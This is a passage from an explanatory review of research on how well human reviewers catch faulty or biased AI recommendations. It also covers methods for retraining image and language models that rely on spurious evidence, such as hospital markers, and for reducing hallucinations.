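| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
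| Standard model with explanations | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

The harm from the biased model was much larger than the benefit from the standard model. Explanations recovered only about 2.3 points of the loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so their true effect could have been zero or slightly harmful. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have recovered less than two thirds of the loss.

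In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour attributes the problem to clinicians having to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A coloured patch over an X-ray does not show what the model found there. To object, the clinician has to know that the patch is irrelevant to the diagnosis and conclude that the prediction is therefore unreliable.

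Explanations may add little even when nobody has tampered with the model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw an attribution map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The surgeons completed the three conditions in that order, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

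### Recommendations that discriminate

#### Professionals who knew about the bias

The clinicians had to discover the fault for themselves. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) examined what people do when they are told about a fault. The study, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had 1,411 participants who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

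Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. Participants' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. 460 participants decided alone, 474 received advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received advice from a "generic" model that used both. The researchers told the group with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They also showed everyone with a model how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade.

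Even when the model clearly favoured one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they followed the fair model no more often than the generic one. The advice still affected which groups they favoured. Participants who decided alone favoured women and Germans. Those advised by the fair model favoured Germans but not women. Those advised by the generic model, which favoured men and Germans, discriminated against women and Italians.

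Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice, rather than *automation bias*, the tendency to follow it blindly. Participants objected often but not selectively. A reviewer who rejects nearly half of all recommendations, whether good or bad, looks independent but does little to filter out the bad ones.

The researchers had told the participants about the bias, so their decisions don't show that they were unable to see it. Most participants also had a financial reason to go along with it, because they would have earned more by always following whichever model they had. The generic hiring model predicted performance with 91.3% accuracy and the fair one with 84.5%. In later interviews and workshops, 13 participants saw their role as representing their employer. They put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when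 the two conflicted, and training people to recognise discrimination would not change that priority.

#### Online participants with four minutes per decision

Reviewers followed advice far more closely in *No Thoughts Just AI*, an experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington and Indiana University. They recruited 528 people online, most with little or no hiring experience. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates for interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, of whom two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unsuitable.

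Each participant did this four times, once without advice and then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Wilson and colleagues based the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked résumés. Because participants chose three people, they almost always had to favour one group by two to one. The table shows how often the AI and the participants favoured white candidates for well-paid jobs.

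| AI recommendations | AI favoured white candidates | Participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.3% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90.4% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9.3% |

Participants reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly. They resisted the severe bias a little, but it still determined most of their choices. They also followed the bias in both directions, so existing prejudice can't explain the result.

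The candidates were about equally good, which makes the 90% figure less alarming. Someone with no preference between them lost nothing by taking the AI's suggestion, and the experiment does not establish that people would pass over a better candidate on a model's recommendation. This makes little difference to applicants from the group the model disfavours, who still lose their interviews.

The 90% and the European study's 55% also measure different things. The 90% is how often participants favoured a group across a set of three choices, while the 55% is how often participants chose the better-graded person in a pair. The conditions differed too, because the European participants worked in the field, had been warned about the generic model, and knew that their pay depended on the outcome.

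### Explanations that are empty or wrong

A reviewer who cannot judge an output directly may judge the explanation instead. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) tested this in *My, my, how can I resist you?* with *bogus explanations*, which are plausible but entirely unfaithful. They asked 80 people to say whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had finished first or last. Participants read the lyrics, heard 20 seconds of music and gave their own answers. They then saw an AI's predictions and could change their answers.

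The researchers chose the predictions themselves, without a real AI, and made exactly half of them wrong. For 40 of the participants, they also picked a random line from each song and had ChatGPT write an explanation as if that line had decided the prediction. In one explanation, ChatGPT praised a singer's "emotive delivery", although the supposed AI used only the lyrics.

People who saw these explanations were less likely to follow the AI's suggestions and more critical of its performance, yet they reported trusting it more than the other group did. The explanations therefore created some unearned confidence in the AI, but not blind obedience. Both findings are tentative. The group with explanations had already done better before seeing any advice (70% correct against 63%), so they may have had better reason to keep their own answers. Only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire.

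*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found a similar split, but in the opposite direction. Adding an explanation to a classifier that was right 97% of the time lowered the trust people reported, but they accepted its predictions more readily with a faithful explanation than with none. Explanations made no difference for a classifier that was right 3% of the time, because participants did not trust it in any condition. A survey of how much staff trust a system may therefore be a poor measure of how often they follow it.

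An explanation can also contain a factual error when the answer is right. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, in *Imperfect Natural Language Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied this with pictures of birds. In one example, the model correctly identified a cerulean warbler but wrongly said it had a grey head. In another, it misidentified a bird as an American goldfinch but described that species correctly. Participants took a short test of their knowledge of birds, then identified 12 birds, each before and after seeing the model's advice. The advice covered each combination of right or wrong answer and right or wrong explanation three times.

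Morrison and colleagues report that incorrect explanations and participants' expertise both influenced how participants relied on the advice and how well they performed with it. They warn that such explanations can deceive people. Someone who knows warblers could dismiss the wrong description and keep the right answer, while a beginner might reject the answer or, worse, wrongly learn that the species has a grey head.

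### Doubting, checking and relying

Several of these results look contradictory only because "trust" covers different things. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors*, reviewed research on how people respond to false answers from chatbots and separated three responses that earlier studies often confused:

- *Scepticism* is recognising that an answer is wrong or may need checking.
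- *Verification* is using another source to check it.
- *Reliance* is using the answer in a decision.

Suppose an airline's chatbot tells a passenger that a missed connection qualifies for a refund. The passenger may doubt this but still rely on it and book a new ticket without checking, because the flight leaves in ten minutes. Another passenger may have no particular doubts but look up the rule out of habit.

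Wilson and colleagues also found that people used AI recommendations they considered poor. Even among participants who called the recommendations poor, severe AI bias against white candidates for well-paid jobs reduced how often they favoured white candidates by about 45 percentage points.

An organisation that wants to improve its reviews therefore needs to know which response its reviewers lack. A warning that chatbots make mistakes might increase scepticism, but it would do little for employees who are already doubtful and have no time to check. A link to the source document helps reviewers verify a claim only if something prompts them to open it.

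### Why reviewers succeed in some studies and fail in others

In most of the studies where people did well, they had knowledge that the system lacked. In an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, researchers cite child welfare experts in the UK who corrected faulty algorithmic advice and ordinary users who spotted false statements by ChatGPT. But in the researchers' own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

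Expertise is less useful when the person and the model find the same cases difficult. Spillner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a model's confidence scores helped people judge when to trust it. The scores did not improve people's decisions, because the people and the model tended to be wrong on the same cases. An invented citation is easier to catch, because even a novice can search for the title.

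Task difficulty also matters. Wilson and colleagues cite research in which people over-relied on AI less often when the task was easy, and other research in which explanations helped more when the task was hard. The neurosurgeons' small gain from attribution maps suggests that explanations do not always help much with hard tasks.

Experiments and workplaces probably differ most in how often faults occur. Half of the predictions in the bird study were wrong, although the model had been wrong on only 255 (about 14%) of the 1,864 test pictures they were drawn from. If half of the 1,000 outputs in the earlier example were faulty instead of 5%, the same reviewer would be right in 350 of 400 objections (88%) instead of 27%, and would regularly see that objecting was worthwhile. When faults are rare, most objections turn out to be mistaken, and a sensible reviewer may start to object less.

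Reviewers also need time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists short presentation times, badly designed interfaces, and lapses in attention, motivation or training among the things that stop people from noticing signs of a problem. Wilson and colleagues set the four-minute limit in their hiring experiment to match the pace of real résumé screening. Participants chose the plainly unsuitable candidate in 345 of 2,300 trials (15%), even though the AI never recommended that person. The researchers excluded these trials from the analysis, which may have made participants look slightly more obedient to the AI than they were.

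Finally, reviewers have preferences of their own. German and Italian participants in the European study each preferred applicants of their own nationality, and this affected their choices as much with a model as without one. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that reviewers overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences. Letting people override a model can therefore introduce discrimination as well as correct it.

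### Remedies and their costs

#### Deciding before seeing the advice

Asking reviewers to record their own answer first is one of several *cognitive forcing functions*, design features that make people think before they accept a suggestion. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* includes an experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues paired incorrect AI suggestions about nutrition with such features and concluded that the features can reduce overreliance.

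Answering first gives reviewers something to compare with the AI's advice, but it takes time. Participants in the Eurovision study spent about two minutes on their own answers and three minutes reviewing them with the AI's suggestions. Their answers were slightly less accurate after the review, though not significantly. The study had no group that saw the advice straight away, so it cannot show how much worse participants might have done without answering first.

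The larger problem is that people may keep their own first answer when it is wrong. Suppose a model is right on 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a reviewer working alone is right 80% of the time, whether or not the model is. They would disagree on 230 questions, with the reviewer right on 40 and the model right on 190. A reviewer who always kept the first answer would correct 40 of the model's 50 errors but introduce 190 new ones. Disagreement is more useful as a signal to look something up or ask a colleague, though that would take 230 further checks to find 40 errors.

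In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people reviewed an AI's plan and draft in five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. The experiment measured both overreliance, which meant accepting a draft with errors (a miss), and underreliance, which meant doubting or correcting a sound one (a false alarm). Participants were generally less accurate on the tasks with errors. Only some of the differences in overreliance between the designs used to prompt thinking were statistically significant. The choice of design may therefore matter, but adding a prompt to think does not guarantee that reviewers will avoid overreliance.

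#### Training, warnings and confidence scores

Sterz and colleagues (2024) report in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that training reviewers and displaying confidence scores have inconsistent benefits. One reason may be that almost any number reassures people. Spillner and colleagues cite an experiment in which stating the model's accuracy increased trust even when the stated accuracy was 50%, which is no better than guessing on a question with two equally likely answers.

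Wilson and colleagues gave participants a five-minute *implicit association test*, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Employers use similar tests in unconscious bias training. When participants took the test before choosing candidates rather than afterwards, their choices followed stereotypes less. For example, they chose Black candidates for well-paid jobs 13% more often. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant overall effect that depended on the type of job, but no individual comparison was significant. This is enough to justify a larger trial, but not buying the training. The study also did not follow participants beyond the session, so any benefit might be short-lived.

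#### Guidance and regular tests

The professionals in the European study asked for clearer guidance on when to override a model, and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Guidance that the company wants discriminatory advice rejected could spare employees from having to choose between fairness and their employer's apparent interests, a conflict that training in detection doesn't address. Feedback is harder to provide because a bank, for example, learns whether the people it lent to repaid their loans, but not whether the people it turned away would have.

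The EDPS (2025), the European Union's data protection supervisor, warns that adding a person to a decision process does not in itself ensure better outcomes. An employer can find out whether its reviewers make a difference by mixing outputs with known faults into their ordinary work and recording how many of these they catch (the hit rate) and how often they flag sound outputs (the false alarm rate). The test needs a fair number of planted faults. If a reviewer catches seven out of ten, the margin of error on the 70% hit rate is roughly 28 percentage points either way. With 100 planted faults and the same hit rate, it is about 9. Someone also has to remove the planted faults before they affect a patient or an applicant. Reviewers who know about the test may be more alert than usual, and a high rate of planted faults would make the work easier than the real task, where most outputs are sound.

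## Correcting a model that relies on the wrong evidence

A doctor who rejects a model's faulty diagnosis corrects one output, but the model will make the same mistake on the next similar X-ray. To prevent that, developers have to change the model. They can change its training data, the loss it learns to minimise, its internal representation of the input, or only its last layer. They also need to test whether the change worked, and overall accuracy is a poor test of that.

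### Why average accuracy cannot confirm a repair

Suppose a test set has 950 majority cases, where a shortcut gives the right answer, and 50 minority cases, where it gives the wrong one. A model that is right on 98% of the majority cases and 40% of the minority cases answers 931 + 20 = 951 correctly, for an overall accuracy of 95.1%. After a repair, the model is right on 96% of the majority cases and 70% of the minority cases, or 912 + 35 = 947 in total. Its errors on the minority cases have halved, from 30 to 15, but its overall accuracy has fallen to 94.7%.

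The improvement shows up in worst-group accuracy, which rises from 40% to 70%, and in *average group accuracy*, the mean of the groups' separate accuracies, which rises from 69% to 83%. Researchers usually define the groups by combining the label with the spurious feature. For a hospital marker on chest X-rays, the four groups would be pneumonia with and without the marker, and healthy lungs with and without it. Someone therefore has to know about the marker and record which test images have it.

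In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained a classifier to judge whether a small square was dark or bright. Background brightness predicted the answer in 98% of the training pictures. The classifier scored 97.5% on validation pictures with the same correlation, but its worst-group accuracy on a balanced test set was 1.8%.

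### Changing the training data

The simplest correction is to discard cases from the larger groups until all the groups are the same size, which removes the correlation. The size of the smallest group then determines how much data is left. If the four groups have 490, 10, 10 and 490 pictures, only 40 of the 1,000 remain.

*Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (CFKD) adds minority cases instead:

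1. A generative model alters each training picture slightly until the classifier changes its answer.
2. A teacher, ideally a human expert, judges whether the correct label has changed too.
3. If it has not, the classifier responded to something irrelevant, and the developer adds the altered picture to the training data with its original label.
4. The developer discards the other altered pictures and trains the classifier further on the enlarged collection.

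For example, a classifier might recognise smiles by a bold watermark that is common in pictures of smiling people. The generator makes the watermark bolder on a picture of a serious face, and the classifier switches to "smiling". The teacher sees that the person is still serious. The original collection had no pictures like this one, with a serious face and a bold watermark.

CFKD does not need group labels. According to Delzer and Bender, it can work even when the correlation is perfect and the minority groups are empty, so that there would be nothing for rebalancing to keep. But it needs a generator that can make realistic changes, and it takes a lot of the teacher's time. Delzer and Bender generated four altered versions of each picture, so the teacher would have to make 4,000 judgements for a collection of 1,000 pictures.

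### Changing the loss

Developers can also leave the data alone and penalise the model for relying on the wrong part of the input. Ross and colleagues introduced a loss for this in 2017 under the name "Right for the Right Reasons". Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, give it as

L = −Σ<sub>n</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> y<sub>nk</sub> log ŷ<sub>nk</sub> + λ Σ<sub>n</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> (A<sub>ni</sub> × ∂/∂x<sub>ni</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> log ŷ<sub>nk</sub>)² + γ Σ<sub>j</sub> θ<sub>j</sub>²

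The first term rewards right answers by shrinking as the model gives the correct labels higher probabilities. For picture n, y<sub>nk</sub> is 1 if k is the correct label and 0 otherwise, and ŷ<sub>nk</sub> is the probability the model gives to label k.

The second term penalizes the model for relying on the wrong evidence. The derivative measures how strongly the model's log-probabilities would respond to a small change in pixel i. A<sub>ni</sub> is 1 if an expert has marked that pixel as irrelevant and 0 if not, so the penalty applies only to sensitivity to irrelevant pixels. Squaring makes the penalty the same whether the pixel raises or lowers the probabilities.

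The third term discourages large values of the model's parameters θ<sub>j</sub>, which helps prevent overfitting. λ and γ set the weights of the second and third terms.

Suppose the derivative is 3 for a pixel in a hospital marker and 2 for a pixel in the lung, and the expert has marked only the first as irrelevant. The penalty is (1 × 3)² + (0 × 2)² = 9. If training reduces the marker pixel's derivative from 3 to 1, the penalty falls to 1, and the lung pixel's derivative can stay at 2.

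The right value of λ depends on the task. Koebler and colleagues used λ = 1 for medical images. In a test with handwritten digits, accuracy and the share of relevance on the digit improved as they raised λ towards 100,000. Accuracy dropped sharply at about that value because the term for right answers had become negligible.

*Group distributionally robust optimization* (Group DRO) also changes the training objective, but it uses no explanations, which makes it a useful comparison. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, in which 50 minority cases out of 1,000 count for 5%. Group DRO calculates the loss L<sub>g</sub> for each group separately and minimises

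L = Σ<sub>g</sub> w<sub>g</sub> L<sub>g</sub>

The weight w<sub>g</sub> grows for groups that have had a high loss, so a small group can dominate training. The developer must know the group of every training and validation case, but doesn't have to mark where the spurious feature is.

Group DRO can fail when a large network memorises the minority cases. The training loss on those cases then falls to almost zero, but the model still uses the shortcut on new cases. Developers therefore combine Group DRO with a strong penalty on large parameters and stop training early.

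### Changing the internal representation

Some spurious features, such as a colour cast over the whole picture, have no region that an expert could mark. The *Class Artifact Compensation* (ClArC) methods instead locate the feature in the model's activations. They compare pictures with and without the feature and find the direction v that separates the two sets of activations, for example by taking the difference between their averages, as with the mean shift for hallucinations. The pictures all have the same label, because otherwise the direction would also capture legitimate differences between the classes.

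*Projective ClArC* (P-ClArC) then removes the feature from every input. If a is the list of activations, z is the average for pictures without the feature and v has length 1, the method replaces a with

h(a) = a − (v · a)v + (v · z)v

This correction sets the component along v to its average value in pictures without the feature and leaves everything else unchanged. Suppose a model has two activations, the first for clouding in the lung and the second for the marker, so the marker's direction is v = (0, 1). An X-ray has activations a = (3, 5), and the average over X-rays without the marker is z = (2, 1). The result is (3, 1), which keeps the clouding activation at 3 and lowers the marker activation from 5 to 1.

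The two directions are rarely so separate. If the method found the direction v = (0.6, 0.8), the same X-ray would become (0.72, 1.96) and lose most of the evidence of clouding. The method also applies to all labels at once, although a feature irrelevant to one label may be valid evidence for another.

*Right Reason ClArC* (RR-ClArC) trains the model to ignore the direction instead of deleting it. It adds a penalty to the loss,

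L<sub>RR</sub> = (∇<sub>a</sub>[m · f(a)] · v)²

where f(a) is the list of scores that the later layers give to the labels, and m selects the labels that need correcting. The gradient shows how those scores would respond to a change in the activations, so the penalty is high if moving along v would change them. The idea is the same as in Right for the Right Reasons, with an internal direction in place of marked pixels.

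### Retraining the last layer

*Deep Feature Reweighting* (DFR) assumes that the model has already learned to recognise the relevant evidence but gives it too little weight. The developer freezes everything except the last layer, which turns the model's internal features into label scores, and retrains that layer on a small set of pictures with equal numbers from each group. These pictures should not have been used to train the model before. Retraining one layer is quick, but it cannot help if the earlier layers never learned to recognise the relevant evidence.

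DFR needs group labels for the balanced set. Ravuru and Srivastava showed that, for text, their short programs for detecting shortcuts can also supply these labels by sorting training examples by whether a shortcut is present. On the online comments, DFR with these labels matched the 70.1% worst-group accuracy it achieved with labels assigned by hand. For deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the correction raised accuracy by up to 12.58 percentage points on HANS, a test for reliance on word overlap. On film reviews, where the edits had revealed no shortcut in use, correcting for the suspected words did not help.

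### Interactive correction

Most of these methods need someone to point out the wrong evidence. In interactive correction, people do this by commenting on the model's explanations. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. Select some examples.
2. Show a person the model's answers with an explanation of each, usually an attribution map.
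3. Ask the person to correct wrong answers and mark wrong reasons.
4. Revise the model using this feedback, and repeat until it is good enough or the budget runs out.

A developer can add the feedback to the loss, as a penalty for wrong reasons or a reward for right ones, or turn it into new training examples. Friedrich and colleagues compared six methods. Four use penalties, one (HINT) uses rewards, and one (CE) adds counterexamples. Two of their datasets had decoy squares that indicated the label in training but not in testing. The third contained photographs of skin lesions. The table gives test accuracy for three of the methods.

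| | Digits with decoys | Clothing with decoys | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| Right for the Right Reasons (penalty) | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| CE (counterexamples) | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |
| HINT (reward) | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
| Trained without decoys | 98.8% | 89.1% | – |

On the two decoy datasets, the penalty restored accuracy to the level of a model trained without decoys. None of the six methods improved accuracy on skin lesions.

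Friedrich and colleagues also scored how much each model still relied on the wrong region. On the digits, Right for the Right Reasons reduced this score from 23.1% to 0.0% when measured with input gradients, but only from 59.8% to 32.1% when measured with LIME, a different explanation method. The loss penalises input gradients directly, so a low gradient score shows mainly that training reduced this penalty. To confirm a repair, a developer should check both worst-group accuracy and an explanation method that was not used in the repair.

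#### A vision-language model that relays expert guidance

Marking regions in hundreds of images takes more time than most specialists have. Koebler and colleagues let experts write a short description of each class instead, and a vision-language model applies it to individual images. An attribution map shows which parts of an image raised the classifier's score, and a clustering step divides these parts into a few segments. GPT-4o compares each segment with the expert's description and generates an argument about whether it is relevant. A second call turns the argument into a yes or no. The irrelevant segments become the mask A in the Right for the Right Reasons loss, and the developer trains the classifier further with this loss.

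The researchers tested the method on X-rays for knee arthritis. In the training data, half of the images of healthy knees contained a hospital tag, but only 2.5% of the images of arthritic knees did. To save computation, the researchers sent GPT-4o only the images on which the classifier was most confident, since shortcuts tend to make a classifier confident. Of these images, 56% contained a tag, compared with 25% of a random selection.

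Worst-group accuracy rose by an average of 16 percentage points over seven training runs, and overall accuracy did not fall. Discarding majority cases raised worst-group accuracy more but significantly lowered overall accuracy. DFR didn't help. The 16-point gain was with GPT-4o, which was correct on 87% of the segments. The gain was 9 points with GPT-4o-mini, which was correct on only 42%, and 20 points with GPT-5, which was correct on all of them. Results varied so much between runs that the difference between the GPT-4o and GPT-5 gains may be due to chance.

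In a user study, 18 people with a background in data science agreed with GPT-4o's choice of irrelevant segments in 88% of cases. In 86% of cases, they judged the classifier's explanations closer to their expectations after the correction. The second figure measures how plausible the explanations seemed to participants, so the rise in worst-group accuracy is better evidence that the classifier changed.

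The method depends on what experts can describe, and some recognise a disease by patterns they have never had to put into words. It also works best when relevant and irrelevant evidence are in different places. For photographs of skin lesions, GPT-4o marked everything outside the lesion as irrelevant. This removes shortcuts nobody anticipated, such as shadows, but it would also discourage the classifier from using any valid evidence in the surrounding skin.

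### The Berlin comparison

Developers of correction methods usually test them on different data, which makes their results hard to compare. Delzer and Bender, at the Technische Universität Berlin, applied five methods to the same faulty classifiers. They deliberately made the task hard by limiting each dataset, except one that was already small, to 800 training pictures and 200 validation pictures. In these datasets, each minority group had only eight training pictures and two validation pictures.

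The datasets were the squares described above, faces with a watermark that predicted smiling, faces in which gender predicted blond hair, tissue samples in which a hospital's colour cast predicted cancer, and ovarian follicles whose size predicted their stage of growth. All but the last came in two versions. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature was linked with both labels, which left two minority groups. In the asymmetric version, the feature was nearly absent from one class and evenly split in the other, which left one minority group. The table gives average group accuracy on test data, in per cent, when the methods that need group labels were given correct ones. The means in the last row are simple averages of the nine results.

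| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
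| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Tissue, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

The three explanation-based methods (P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD) generally did better than DFR and Group DRO. CFKD was the most consistent, coming first on six of the nine datasets and second on two. On the symmetric squares, it raised worst-group accuracy from 1.8% to 88.3%.

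CFKD failed on the asymmetric tissue samples, where average group accuracy did not change and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 75.6% on the same samples. Delzer and Bender could not find the cause of CFKD's failure because judging whether an altered tissue sample is realistic requires an expert.

Several features of the comparison favour CFKD. Its teacher was a second classifier trained on balanced data without the spurious correlation, so CFKD had information the other methods lacked. A developer who had such a classifier could use it directly, although a human expert might be the teacher instead. DFR had no fresh data and had to reuse 32 training pictures. The faulty classifiers already labelled most of these correctly, so DFR could learn little from them. For the follicles, where it had 93 pictures per group, DFR came within about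 a point of CFKD. Bender is also the lead author of the paper that introduced CFKD, so an independent replication would be valuable.

#### Missing group labels

Delzer and Bender then repeated the tests without giving the methods correct group labels. They used SpRAy, which clusters attribution maps, to find the groups. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so they outlined the clusters by hand. Even then, they got usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. In the symmetric smiling dataset, only 20% of the pictures that SpRAy assigned to one minority group belonged there.

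Poor labels can make a correction harmful. RR-ClArC raised average group accuracy on the follicles from 72.5% to 79.8% with correct labels, but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's labels. P-ClArC improved on the uncorrected classifier in all five cases. CFKD was unaffected because it doesn't use group labels.

#### Too few minority cases to choose a model

Correction methods have settings, such as λ or the layer in which to look for a direction, which developers choose by validation score. If a minority group has only two validation pictures, accuracy for that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A classifier that is right on just 30% of such cases still has a 9% chance of getting both pictures right. If a developer tries 100 settings that are all this bad, about nine will appear perfect for that group.

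This lowered P-ClArC's test score on the follicles. The version with the best validation score reached 76.6%, while one that differed only in how it calculated the direction would have reached 81.1%. RR-ClArC was affected most because it has more settings and is very sensitive to them. The problem also affects worst-group accuracy when it is used as a final check. A hospital with a handful of minority cases may do better to keep them for testing than to use them for choosing between settings.

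### When one shortcut replaces another

A correction that targets one spurious feature leaves any others in place. Suppose a hospital marker agrees with the label in 98% of the training X-rays and the scan's overall brightness agrees in 90%. Before the correction, the classifier gains little from using brightness. Once the loss penalises use of the marker, brightness becomes the next easiest way to get most answers right, and the classifier may rely on it more.

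Worst-group accuracy can miss this substitution. If brightness agrees with the label 90% of the time in each of the four groups defined by marker and label, a classifier that uses only brightness will have a worst-group accuracy of 90%. The classifier would look repaired, although it had learned nothing about pneumonia. Also grouping the images by brightness would reveal the fault but double the number of groups to eight. Ten yes-or-no features and two labels would give 2,048 groups, most of them empty in a collection of 1,000 images.

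The Berlin comparison does not show how often this happens in practice, since it targeted one spurious feature per dataset. Delzer and Bender leave open the effect of several. But their clustering also found features they had not planned, including a black bar that appeared only on healthy tissue samples and background colours that seemed to go with hair colour, so a classifier that lost its first shortcut would have had others available.

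Some methods are less exposed to the problem. A mask over everything outside a skin lesion covers any shortcut there, including unknown ones. CFKD can in theory correct several shortcuts at once, because its generator can change a different feature in each altered version of a picture. After a correction with any method, the developer can compute new attribution maps and check them for new patterns.

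### Whether a penalty teaches the right reasons

Teaching a model to stop using the wrong evidence does not necessarily teach it to use the right evidence. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, argue that this limits the whole Right for the Right Reasons approach. They also object that the penalty relies on gradients, which can be an unreliable guide to what the model uses. Finally, they note that the loss terms for right answers and right reasons can pull the parameters in opposite directions, so that training slows down or settles on a poor solution.

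One proposed method alternates between two stages. The first trains the model on labels as usual. In the second, the model processes each picture twice, once whole and once with everything hidden except the region an expert marked as the reason for the label. Training then adjusts an added layer so that the model's internal features for the whole picture resemble those for the marked region alone.

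Tao and Shokri trained models to tell simple drawings of foxes, which had triangular heads, from drawings of cats, which had round ones. They then tested the models on plain triangles and circles to see whether they had learned the intended rule. With 50 balanced training pictures, average accuracy was 58.7% for models trained on labels alone, 61.6% with the gradient penalty and 77.2% with the two-stage method. With 1,000 pictures, 90% of them from one class, the figures were 83.4%, 82.4% and 82.5% respectively, so the two-stage method no longer had an advantage.

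All four penalty methods that Friedrich and colleagues tested improved accuracy on both decoy datasets. Tao and Shokri cite the study as evidence that penalties often fail to improve on ordinary training, which is true for the skin lesions but not for these two datasets. HINT, which rewards the right reasons, can also fail, and it was the only method that did so on the clothing pictures.

The results are compatible if the outcome depends on what else the model can learn. The decoy tests had plenty of pictures, and the shapes of digits are easy to learn, so once the penalty stopped the model from using the decoy, it learned the digits from the labels. Fifty pictures may be too few for a model to learn the right rule, and a penalty adds no information about that rule. Friedrich and colleagues point out that people usually find it easier to say what is irrelevant than what is relevant, so penalties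 will remain attractive even where the model learns less from them.

### Correcting language models

People can correct a language model by inspecting its internal features. In a method called SHIFT, Marks and colleagues identified the features that contributed to a text classifier's output, had a person judge whether each was relevant to the task by looking at the inputs that activated it, and switched off the irrelevant ones. If a model that sorts biographies by profession relied on a feature for female pronouns, the person would remove that feature and keep one for medical vocabulary. The method needs no minority cases, because the person judges features instead of examples. However, the person must interpret each feature correctly, and removing a feature that responds to both pronouns and medical words would also remove relevant evidence.

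For hallucination, the wrong evidence is harder to isolate, and training a model to refuse works less well when spurious correlations make its guesses look like knowledge. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Pro first checked claims in Gemma's answers by searching the web, and the researchers trained probes to predict its verdicts from Gemma's activations. The training then worked as follows:

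1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is false.
2. For a claim that seems false, a separate prompt asks the model to maintain, retract or correct it.
3. Other probes score the retraction or correction.
4. Reinforcement learning makes responses with high scores more likely.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the retrained model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The remaining 13 came from the corrections themselves. The retrained model without the probes would therefore reduce hallucinations by about 10%. Adding the probes and inserted corrections to the original model reduced them by roughly 31%.

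The retrained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it did not reach the 10% by saying less. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed about the same. The largest drop was from 69.2% to 67.2%, on a test of academic knowledge. Using probes for the rewards cost about $3,800 over the first 300 training steps, while having Gemini check every response would have cost an estimated $344,000.

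About two thirds of the false claims were still left uncorrected, because the probes caught 56% of them and the model dealt properly with 58% of those caught. Gemini graded the final results with much the same procedure it had used to label the training data, so any systematic mistakes it made would affect both, although the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand.

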